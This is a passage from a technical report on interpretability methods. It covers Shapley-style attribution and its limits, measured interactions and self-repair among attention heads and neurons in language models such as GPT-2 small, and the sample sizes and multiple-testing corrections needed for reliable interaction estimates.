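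Researchers also disagree about whether the values that replace removed input features should be consistent with the features that remain. Kumar and colleagues describe this choice as a catch-22. If the values are drawn without regard to the remaining features, the model receives inputs unlike any it saw in training. Drawing consistent values requires a separate statistical model of how the features relate, and a feature that the original model ignores can then get credit because it predicts one that the model uses.

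The division also depends on how the researcher splits the model into components. Kumar and colleagues add an exact copy of one feature to a two-feature model and show that the Shapley credits change, even though the two models agree on all realistic data. In the example here, suppose B turns out to be two heads, either of which can produce B's full effect alone. Counting them separately, with no change to the model, gives them 0.82 each, or 1.63 together, up from 1.3, and lowers A's credit from 1.2 to 0.87.

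The choice of metric also affects how credit is divided. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of one simple statistical model's probability, log-odds and yes-or-no decision. The explanations disagreed about the signs of some credits and about which feature mattered most. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that having so many ways to set up the calculation undermines the uniqueness theorem. The theorem picks one division for a given v, but researchers mostly disagree about v. Their own method uses a single baseline and has its own uniqueness proof, but the proof doesn't determine which baseline to use.

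### Impossibility theorems and their conditions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on using the credits given to input features to predict what a model will do, even if a researcher ignores how fair those credits are. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. When a model is just a sum of functions of single features, a linear method bases each feature's credit on that feature's function alone. Two methods that satisfy both conditions are SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

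The task is to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near a given input, such as whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases, from the credit alone. The theorem shows that no decision rule can guarantee better results than random guessing: the rate at which it correctly accepts one hypothesis is at most one minus the rate at which it correctly accepts the other. These rates are worst cases over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem also needs three conditions:

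- The feature varies continuously around its current value. The proof also extends to discrete features with more than a few values.
- The baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

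The proof is easiest to follow for a model with one feature, where completeness makes the credit equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function far from x changes that average, and so the credit, without changing the function's behaviour near x. A function that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have identical credits. This weakness is separate from the trouble with A and B because it involves no interaction.

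The theorem is about worst cases, so its conclusion might not hold for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they were also near chance on images. In theory, gradients do reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

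The theorem does not apply directly to switching components on and off, since each component then has only two states, but a simpler argument does. There are 2^n − 1 separate effects and only n credits, so some models with different effects must get the same credits. A and B have Shapley credits of 1.2 and 1.3, as does the additive pair in the first table of this report, but ablating the first component causes a drop of 0.2 for A and B and 1.2 for the additive pair. The ideal OR pair and the ideal AND pair both get 1.25 for each component, although losing one component does no damage in the first pair and destroys the behaviour in the second.

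### What a declared question settles

Each credit rule corresponds to a definite question about A, and once a researcher has chosen the question, the answer is a fact about the model, not a matter of opinion. The metric falls by 0.2 when A alone fails. A achieves 2.2 by itself, and it adds 1.2 on average when B is as likely to be absent as present. The choice of question determines the estimand, the exact quantity that a procedure estimates.

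*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this reply. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that searching for an explanation becomes an objective problem once researchers specify which queries it should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the smallest expected error, although there may be ties.

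Suppose a researcher queries all four masks of A and B, weights them equally, and fits a constant plus one credit for each component by least squares. The best formula is 1.0, plus 1.2 if A is present, plus 1.3 if B is. It is wrong by 0.5 on every mask, which is the size of the joint Fourier coefficient. If the researcher leaves out the fully ablated mask, the best credits are the ablation credits, and the formula fits the other three masks exactly. Leaving out the intact model instead gives the restoration credits, which also fit exactly. If the researcher uses only the intact and fully ablated models, any two credits that add up to 2.5 fit exactly, so the fit doesn't determine how to divide the effect.

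Rules that answer different questions can differ greatly in how well their credits predict a model's output. *SPEX* masked words in movie reviews and tested how well different credits predicted a sentiment model's output on random masks. It measured surrogate fit, or R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. On reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² was 0.62 for Shapley credits and 0.84 for Banzhaf credits. On reviews of 128 to 255 words, it was 0.63 for Banzhaf credits but −3.94 for Shapley credits, far worse than guessing the mean. Some of that gap may be estimation error, because the method approximated the Shapley values from a limited sample of masks. But Shapley values are meant to divide the total effect, and their axioms don't require them to predict the output for a random mask.

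Researchers who know what they want to find out can often skip credits. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a model with a bounded rate of change responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. For components, the direct test usually takes fewer evaluations. To find out whether removing A and B together is safe, a researcher can remove both and measure the drop of 2.5.

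Stating the question does not make it a good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that a researcher could choose the queries or the allowed explanations so that a favoured account scores best. It asks researchers to report those choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions, not findings.

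## How large are the interactions measured inside language models?

The invented components A and B have an interaction of 2.0, which is four times the sum of their single effects. Pairs of components in real language models usually interact much less. Where researchers have published all the values for a pair, the interaction is seldom more than about a quarter of the sum of the single effects. But a component's interaction with the rest of the model can be far larger. For one head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, it is nearly eight times the head's own ablation effect.

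### One attention head against the rest of the model

Measuring a component's interaction with everything else takes only four runs of the model per pair of prompts because, as with the gates, the noising and denoising effects differ by exactly that interaction:

noising effect = denoising effect − I(component, rest of the model)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effects of noising and denoising every attention head in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. If the interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank the heads in nearly the same order. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32.

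| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, none of them repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
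| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small cover the same 144 heads and the same task, and differ only in the corrupted prompt. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so the heads that detect repetition do similar work on the original and corrupted prompts. Using three new names removes the repetition, which changes the state of those heads and everything that relies on them. The interactions are then larger, and the two rankings agree less.

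The next table gives individual values for the IOI task with new names, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and the ranks are out of 144. For scale, the model's average logit difference on IOI sentences is about 3.6.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | I with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | +2.281 |
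| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | +1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | +0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | −1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | −1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | −0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | −0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all the heads, yet its noising effect is only 0.294. Each score underrates a different part of the circuit. Noising underrates the name movers and the backups that resemble them. The four backups most like name movers fall from ranks 4–12 under denoising to ranks 15–128 under noising. Denoising underrates the heads that detect the repeated name, because their signal is useless unless later heads are in a state to read it. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, while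 denoising ranks only L5H5 there, at 19. Selecting the top 26 heads by noising leaves out fewer heads, only one of the three name movers (L9H6) and one of the four similar backups (L9H0).

The backup heads directly account for little of L9H9's interaction of 2.281. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ablated L9H9 together with each of the eight backups, and the eight pairwise interactions add up to about 0.32. The rest must come from other components or from higher-order interactions.

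Interactions are usually tiny in transformers compiled from programs. Tracr turns short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods because the true mechanism is known in advance. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so separate changes rarely enter the same nonlinear step. A circuit-finding method that ignores interactions can therefore score well on this benchmark and still fail on GPT-2.

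### Self-repair

A large positive interaction means that losing a component does less damage while the rest of the model is working. Researchers have studied one cause of this, called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot fully explain backup heads, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was the cause.

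*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B, on one million tokens of its training text. A head's direct effect is what its output contributes to the final logits. If no later component reacts, ablating the head changes the logits by exactly that amount, and a smaller change is a sign of repair. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in models of other sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete.

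The compensation can come from helpful components doing more or harmful ones doing less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the removals went on, the backups contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the copied answer suppressed it less, until almost no suppression was left by the tenth removal. GPT-2 small behaves similarly on the IOI task, where the negative name mover L10H7 starts to help once the name movers are removed. This fits the small pairwise interactions between L9H9 and the backups, since much of the repair may come from heads not labelled as backups.

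*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measure of the size of the compensation. Ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects. The interactions among these heads therefore equal 0.9 times that sum, well above the usual figure for a pair.

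Gong and colleagues measure a head's effect twice, first in the intact model and then with the name movers ablated. They prove that the change equals the sum of the interactions of every order between that head and the ablated set. For the other 141 heads, this takes 284 evaluations instead of a separate test of every combination. Ranking heads by how much their effect grows puts a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model alone. The figure fell to about 40% when they ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, so the signal is specific to the name movers.

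This result seems to conflict with the finding that three of the backups have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. The two studies' different methods could explain the conflict. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on another prompt and measured the logit difference. Gong and colleagues define ablation as setting the output to zero, and they measure the change in the whole distribution over next tokens.

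A weak ablation effect can have causes other than self-repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models gain from having already seen a block of random tokens. It then ablated the five attention heads that attended most strongly to the token that had followed the current token the first time. This removed 3.6% of the gain in GPT-2 large, 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, and more in the other models, up to 63.7%. The paper attributes the small losses to compensation, but they would also occur without any interaction if dozens of heads each contributed a little and their effects added. Only a joint ablation can distinguish these two explanations.

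### Pairs, and every combination of ten heads

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) scales the interaction between two components by dividing its size by the sum of the sizes of their single effects. A and B score 4 on this scale. Ablating one head and one MLP layer in a circuit for an IOI sentence about Mary and John gave 0.124. This is only one pair on one sentence, but other published values are of the same order of magnitude.

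In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' data, ablating L8H6 lowers performance by 1.214 and ablating L5H5 lowers it by 1.082. Their interaction is −0.503, so the pair scores 0.22. The interaction is negative because L8H6 uses information that L5H5 supplies. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine repetition-detecting heads have negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 have an interaction of +0.630 and score 0.26. A few pairs score higher, such as L9H9 and the backup L10H2 at 0.42, but the heads in those pairs have small individual effects.

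MLP layers give similar figures. In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the metric by 0.374, ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517 and ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, or 0.24 on the relative scale. Layer 2 must partly duplicate the work of layer 1, because a plain chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it, would give negative interactions throughout. Earlier work had described these layers mostly as such a chain.

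All these pairwise values come from models with every other component intact. Aghilar and colleagues measured how interactions change when other heads are missing too. They chose ten heads from the IOI circuit to cover five roles and tested all 1,024 combinations of intact and removed heads, replacing the outputs of removed heads with average outputs. They ran five repetitions with 30 sentences in each. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

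The effect of a head depended heavily on which of the other nine were working. Restoring L8H6 raised the logit difference by between 0.32 and 1.8 across its 512 contexts. Restoring L9H6 lowered it by 1.2 in one context and raised it by 0.2 in another.

For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues report two scores over the 256 contexts that the other eight heads allow. The synergy score is the size of the most negative value of I, and the redundancy score is the most positive value. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured three sets of these pairs, so the results can be compared directly. Each row averages the pairs that one head forms with the four S-inhibition heads.

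| Head paired with the S-inhibition heads | I with all other heads intact (Vaidvanathan and colleagues) | Most negative I in any context (Aghilar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, L5H5 | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| Duplicate token, L3H0 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Previous token, L4H11 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The signs agree, and the extremes are larger than the values from the intact model, as expected. So two groups that used different sentences and replacement values got compatible results for the same heads.

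Aghilar and colleagues describe heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in their enumeration the average synergy score is higher than the average redundancy score, both among name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and among S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039). They also give the strongest net synergy of any pair as 0.193, although the four pairs of L5H5 with the S-inhibition heads average 0.38. In an extension to 26 heads, synergy was the larger score in 204 pairs and redundancy in 121. Three of those 26 heads are not in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

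The measured effect of restoring a head can depend heavily on how it is restored. L9H9 has a denoising effect of +2.575, but when Aghilar and colleagues restored it with the other nine heads ablated, the logit difference fell by 0.052. Denoising inserts the head's output from the clean prompt, which already favours "Mary". Aghilar and colleagues instead let the head recompute its output, and with the S-inhibition heads ablated, it probably had no signal steering it away from "John".

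### Every subset of twelve neurons

The effects of neurons have been much closer to additive. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured all 4,096 subsets of groups of twelve MLP neurons. The main experiment used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz set the neurons to the values they take on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and recorded how far the logit of "Scar" fell relative to the logit of "Simba". Replacing the values of all twelve neurons gave the intermediate answer a higher logit than the correct one on most questions, while replacing those of twelve random neurons never did.

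| Model | Questions | R² of the additive fit | Slope | Interacting pairs | Questions with non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 | 7 of 8 |

The additive fit predicts a subset's effect by summing its neurons' individual effects and multiplying by a constant, the slope. An R² of 0.84 to 0.90 means that the fit accounts for most of the variation among subsets. A slope near 0.8 means that a subset's effect is typically about a fifth smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

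Many weak interactions can make subsets fall a fifth short even when hardly any pairs are counted as interacting. If all twelve neurons had equal effects and every pair interacted equally, each pair would need an interaction of only about −7% of one neuron's effect to produce a slope of 0.8. Yavuz counted a pair as interacting only if its interaction exceeded both 5% of the whole group's effect and three times the measurement noise. The noise came from low-precision arithmetic and reached 0.5 logits in the worst model, so the threshold there was 1.5 logits. None of the IOI pairs above would have passed it. The counts in the table therefore rule out strong pairwise interactions in these groups, but not weak ones that add up.

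The last column does not show interaction either, because a yes-or-no metric can make neurons look redundant even when their effects on the logits add. Suppose the logit margin starts at 2 and each of four neurons lowers it by 1.2, with effects that add. Any two of them flip the answer, so two pairs with no neuron in common can each flip it. This should happen most often when the model is unsure. Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer for 13 of 15 questions with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the analysis exploratory.

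Yavuz describes the results as pilot-scale, with at most 11 questions per model and models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The selection method is a more important limitation because it favours neurons that have large effects on their own. Yavuz estimated every neuron's effect with a gradient formula, measured the 300 most promising neurons one at a time, and kept the six strongest and the next six by the estimate. This method would probably have missed a neuron that acts only together with others or that backs up another.

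### Why the measurements differ

Part of the gap between heads and neurons comes from what each study intervened on. Later IOI heads read what earlier ones wrote at other positions in the sentence, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched each head at every position. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt, and so could not measure any dependence on computation at earlier positions.

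The replacement values matter as much as the unit. In another experiment, Yavuz chose twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27%. The effects added almost perfectly (R² of 0.99), and no pair interacted. But giving the neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activity barely varied between questions. The absence of interactions here is therefore weak evidence about how the model finds a capital city.

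The ways components were selected bias the results in opposite directions. Yavuz's procedure picks components that work alone, while Aghilar and colleagues started from a circuit whose heads were already known to work together. We therefore can't infer from either sample how strongly a typical pair of components interacts. The measurements on all 144 heads avoid this problem, but they give only one total for each head, not its interactions with particular components.

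### The largest models so far

The largest models with explicit ablations of pairs appear to be Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with about three and four billion parameters. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons in Llama and 43 pairs among the top 20 in Qwen, on 16 prompts. The strongest interactions were between neurons in late layers. The paper added up the interactions on each prompt and compared the total with what the single-neuron effects did not explain. The correlation was weak in both models (0.20 in Llama and 0.18 in Qwen), and the paper concludes that the interactions are noise around an additive ranking. With only 16 prompts, though, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

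Other kinds of measurement have been made on larger models. The comparison of noising and denoising includes Llama 3.1, whose smallest model has 8 billion parameters, and Butler and colleagues used random masks to estimate interactions among heads in the 8-billion-parameter version. Neither study tested every pair directly.

Whether interactions grow with model size is still unclear. The rankings from noising and denoising agree less in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 small, which suggests that interactions do grow. But larger models also respond differently to the same pair of prompts, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* did not match the amount removed across its models, so its sweeps cannot answer the question. For still larger models, the public evidence is mostly about whole groups of components. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed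 the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", but according to Yavuz, Goodfire's public account does not describe how subsets of the 18 behave.

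## How many prompts and ablations does a reliable interaction estimate need?

Most measured interactions between pairs of components are a fraction of a logit, so an estimate is useful only if its error is smaller still. The number of prompts this takes depends mainly on whether the researcher reuses them across masks. If the metric has a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts, detecting an interaction of 0.1 logits takes about 3,100 prompts per mask when each mask gets fresh prompts. Running the same prompts under every mask can reduce this to a hundred or fewer.

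### Prompts, masks and rounding

An interaction estimate can be off because the researcher tested only some of the relevant prompts, because they tested only some of the masks, or because the computer rounded its numbers. Reducing one of these errors does not reduce the others. For example, Butler and colleagues tested 5,000 random masks on the same 120 history questions. Testing another 5,000 would show more precisely how accuracy on those questions depends on the heads, but not how far the result holds for other questions. A pairwise interaction in the intact model involves only four masks, so a researcher can run all of them and avoid the error from sampling masks.

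Rounding matters because many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that takes half the memory of the standard 32-bit one. Between 16 and 32, a common range for logits, bfloat16 numbers come in steps of 0.125. The interaction on one prompt combines four logit differences, or eight logits. Each can be off by up to half a step, so rounding the final logits alone can shift the interaction by up to 0.5.

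In the study of twelve-neuron groups, Yavuz measured this error by rerunning 30 subsets per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored intermediate results. Exact arithmetic would have given identical answers both times, but the largest discrepancy ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Averaging over prompts reduces random rounding errors, but not errors that are consistently in one direction. With 32-bit numbers, which Yavuz used for the capital-city questions, the steps between representable values are about 0.000002, and the problem mostly disappears.

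### How the error grows with the order of the interaction

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value over repeated samples. Suppose a researcher draws a fresh set of m prompts for each mask, and the metric has standard deviation σ across prompts. The average for one mask then has variance σ²/m. An interaction among k components adds and subtracts the averages for 2^k masks, one for each way of keeping or ablating the k components. The variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities themselves are subtracted, so

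variance = 2^k σ²/m, and standard error = 2^(k/2) σ/√m.

The standard error is therefore 1.4σ/√m for a single effect, 2σ/√m for a pair and 2.8σ/√m for a triple. If the researcher is limited to N runs in total, each mask gets N/2^k prompts and the standard error becomes 2^k σ/√N. Each additional order then doubles the standard error, so keeping it constant takes four times as many runs.

Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) applies this algebra to a treatment that may work better for men than for women, and the same arithmetic holds for ablations. For the same number of runs, an interaction has twice the standard error of a single effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the single effect's ratio takes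 4² = 16 times as many runs. Measuring a pair takes twice as many masks as measuring a single component, so each mask needs eight times as many prompts.

Gelman shows that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect (80% power) has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. The few interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

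The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman, in his 2023 follow-up, calls this assumption a reasonable baseline and not a law. If the interaction is r times as large as the main effect, the factor is 4/r². An interaction as large as the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one a tenth as large needs 400 times. The factor is about 20 for L5H5 and L8H6 in the IOI circuit, whose interaction is a little under half of either head's own effect.

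Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar rule. If a condition weakens an effect by 70%, a study of that weakening needs four times as many participants per group as a study of the effect itself. The equivalent in a transformer would be a head whose effect falls by 70% when the researcher ablates a second head.

To detect an interaction I with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach the significance threshold, and 0.84 to clear it four times out of five. For a pair, this gives

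m = 4σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / I².

With σ = 1 logit and I = 0.1, m is about 3,100 prompts per mask, or 12,600 runs for the four masks. Measuring an interaction of 0.2 takes a quarter as many.

### Reusing the same prompts

Patching studies usually run the same prompts under all four masks rather than drawing fresh prompts for each. This gives an interaction d for every prompt, and the estimate is the average of d. Its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √m, where m is the number of prompts, so only variation in d across prompts matters. If the model is unusually confident on a prompt, all four values rise and the shared increase cancels. An unusually large effect of one component also cancels, provided the effect is the same with and without the other component.

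If the metric has standard deviation σ under each mask, and its values under any two masks have correlation ρ, then d has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 would cut the 3,100 prompts to about 310.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used this design with 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The half-width of their 95% confidence intervals is 1.96 standard deviations divided by √1000, so multiplying it by about 16 recovers the standard deviation. The table lists the results for several heads' interactions with the rest of the model. The last column is the approximate number of prompt pairs that would give 80% power if the true average equaled the measured one.

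| Head | I with the rest | Standard deviation across prompt pairs | Prompt pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | +2.281 ± 0.066 | 1.06 | Fewer than 10 |
| L10H0 | +0.443 ± 0.037 | 0.60 | 15 |
| L10H6 | +0.132 ± 0.014 | 0.23 | 25 |
| L11H10 | −0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.10 | 170 |
| L11H9 | −0.015 ± 0.003 | 0.05 | 80 |
| L11H2 | −0.002 ± 0.005 | 0.08 | More than 10,000 |

The small interactions in the table also vary less between prompts, so most of them take fewer prompts to detect than the formula for fresh prompts gives. Even the −0.004 interaction between one S-inhibition head and one repetition-detecting head has a confidence interval that excludes zero, so its standard deviation across prompts must be below about 0.07 logits. With fresh prompts for each mask and σ = 1, detecting an interaction that small would take nearly two million prompts per mask.

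A precise average can still predict individual prompts poorly. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 IOI heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The average interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads was −2.52 ± 0.08. Yet on 140 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads reduced the logit difference by at least as much as ablating the circuit alone.

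### Testing every pair

These numbers all apply to a pair that the researcher picked in advance. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and even if none of them interacted, a test at the 5% level would flag about 515. With 100 fresh prompts per mask and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.2, and the largest of 10,296 estimates would typically be about 0.8 from noise alone. That is larger than the +0.630 between L8H6 and L10H7, one of the strongest interactions measured in the IOI circuit.

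The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The significance threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.57 standard errors, and the number of prompts per mask rises to

4 × (4.57 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 11,700.

This is less than four times the figure for a single pair, although there are 10,296 times as many tests. Running all the masks adds more compute than the extra prompts do. The intact model, 144 single ablations and 10,296 double ablations together require about 122 million runs. At the speed Butler and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B, that would take one GPU up to 20 days. Reusing prompts helps here too. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, about 260 prompts are enough even after the correction, and the same experiment takes about 11 hours.

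A researcher who wants a list of promising pairs may accept a few false positives. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of false positives on the list, rather than the chance of having any. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the pairs from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no interaction). It then finds the last rank r at which the p-value is below 0.05 × r/10,296 and accepts every pair up to that rank.

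The threshold therefore becomes more lenient as the number of real interactions grows. If the real interactions are all 0.1, finding 80% of them with fresh prompts for each mask takes about 9,800 prompts per mask when 10 pairs interact, about 7,000 when 200 do, and about 5,500 when 1,000 do. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Tests of different pairs are not independent, because they share prompts and single ablations, so a cautious researcher would confirm the selected pairs on new prompts. This also avoids the overestimation that comes from picking the largest values.

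*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows what happens without any correction. It correlates the internal activity of BERT, a language model, with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and finds scattered significant results. The model's weights were random, so it could not have learned anything about sentiment. A correction should remove those results, but it would not help with an effect that is real but irrelevant to the question being studied.

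### Sampling the masks

A researcher may want a pair's average interaction over many states of the other components, not just its interaction in the intact model. The Shapley interaction index is one such average. There are too many states to test them all, so researchers sample them, which introduces mask error even when the prompts are fixed.

Permutation sampling restores the components one by one in a random order. It measures the interaction between two neighbours in that order with everything earlier in place and everything later ablated. After M samples for a pair, the standard error is τ/√M, where τ is the standard deviation of the pair's interaction across these states. Getting enough samples for each pair is hard. One random order of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has 143 neighbouring pairs, so a given pair comes up once in 72 orders on average, and a given triple once in 3,432.

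*SHAP-IQ* (2023) avoids this by using every mask to estimate every interaction. For each interaction, it multiplies the metric under each mask by a weight, which depends on how many components the mask keeps and how many of those belong to the interacting set. It then divides by the probability of drawing that mask and averages the results. It tests the smallest and largest masks exhaustively and samples the rest. It also tracks the variance of each estimate, so every interaction has its own standard error.

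Weighting single masks gives noisier estimates than permutation sampling, which compares four masks that differ only in the pair and so cancels whatever the other components contribute equally to all four. In the simplest case, with K uniformly random masks and a metric whose average has been subtracted, the standard error for a small interaction of order k is about 2^k s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the metric across masks. This is the same formula as for fresh prompts, with masks in place of prompts. If s is 1 logit, detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 12,600 masks for a pair and 50,000 for a triple.

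A single set of sampled masks can be used to estimate the interactions of all pairs, but measuring every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads directly in the intact model takes only 10,441 masks. Sampling therefore saves nothing for pairs and is worthwhile only if the researcher wants the average over states. It can save a lot for triples, which are 47 times as numerous.

SVARM-IQ, a related method, groups the masks by size and by which members of the set they keep, then averages within each group. This removes the noise caused by differences between groups but not the noise caused by variation within them.

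These estimators do not assume that interactions are rare or involve few components. If the K masks are drawn independently from the stated distribution, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of an error larger than ε by the variance of a single draw divided by Kε². This bound is conservative, requiring about five times as many masks for 95% confidence as the normal approximation. It applies to one interaction at a time, on a fixed set of prompts, and to the average over states rather than the interaction in the intact model.

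Because these methods make so few assumptions, they keep a running estimate for every set of components up to the chosen order, which takes more computation. Butler and colleagues put the practical limit of the SHAP-IQ framework at around 20 features and left both methods out of their comparisons, which involved up to several hundred features. Methods that assume sparse interactions can handle more features.

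### How much do discovered circuits change?

Circuit discovery usually scores thousands of edges, the connections between components, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so small errors near the cut-off change which edges survive. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects on individual prompts and found that an edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

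With a large dataset, neither ratio prevents a precise estimate of the mean. A standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean with 100 prompts. Selecting edges is less stable because many have similar scores, and a slight change reorders them. Méloux and colleagues tested this by making 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original prompts. They found a circuit from each with EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts.

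| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |

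Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8. Of the eight model-task combinations for which they give bootstrap figures, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this threshold.

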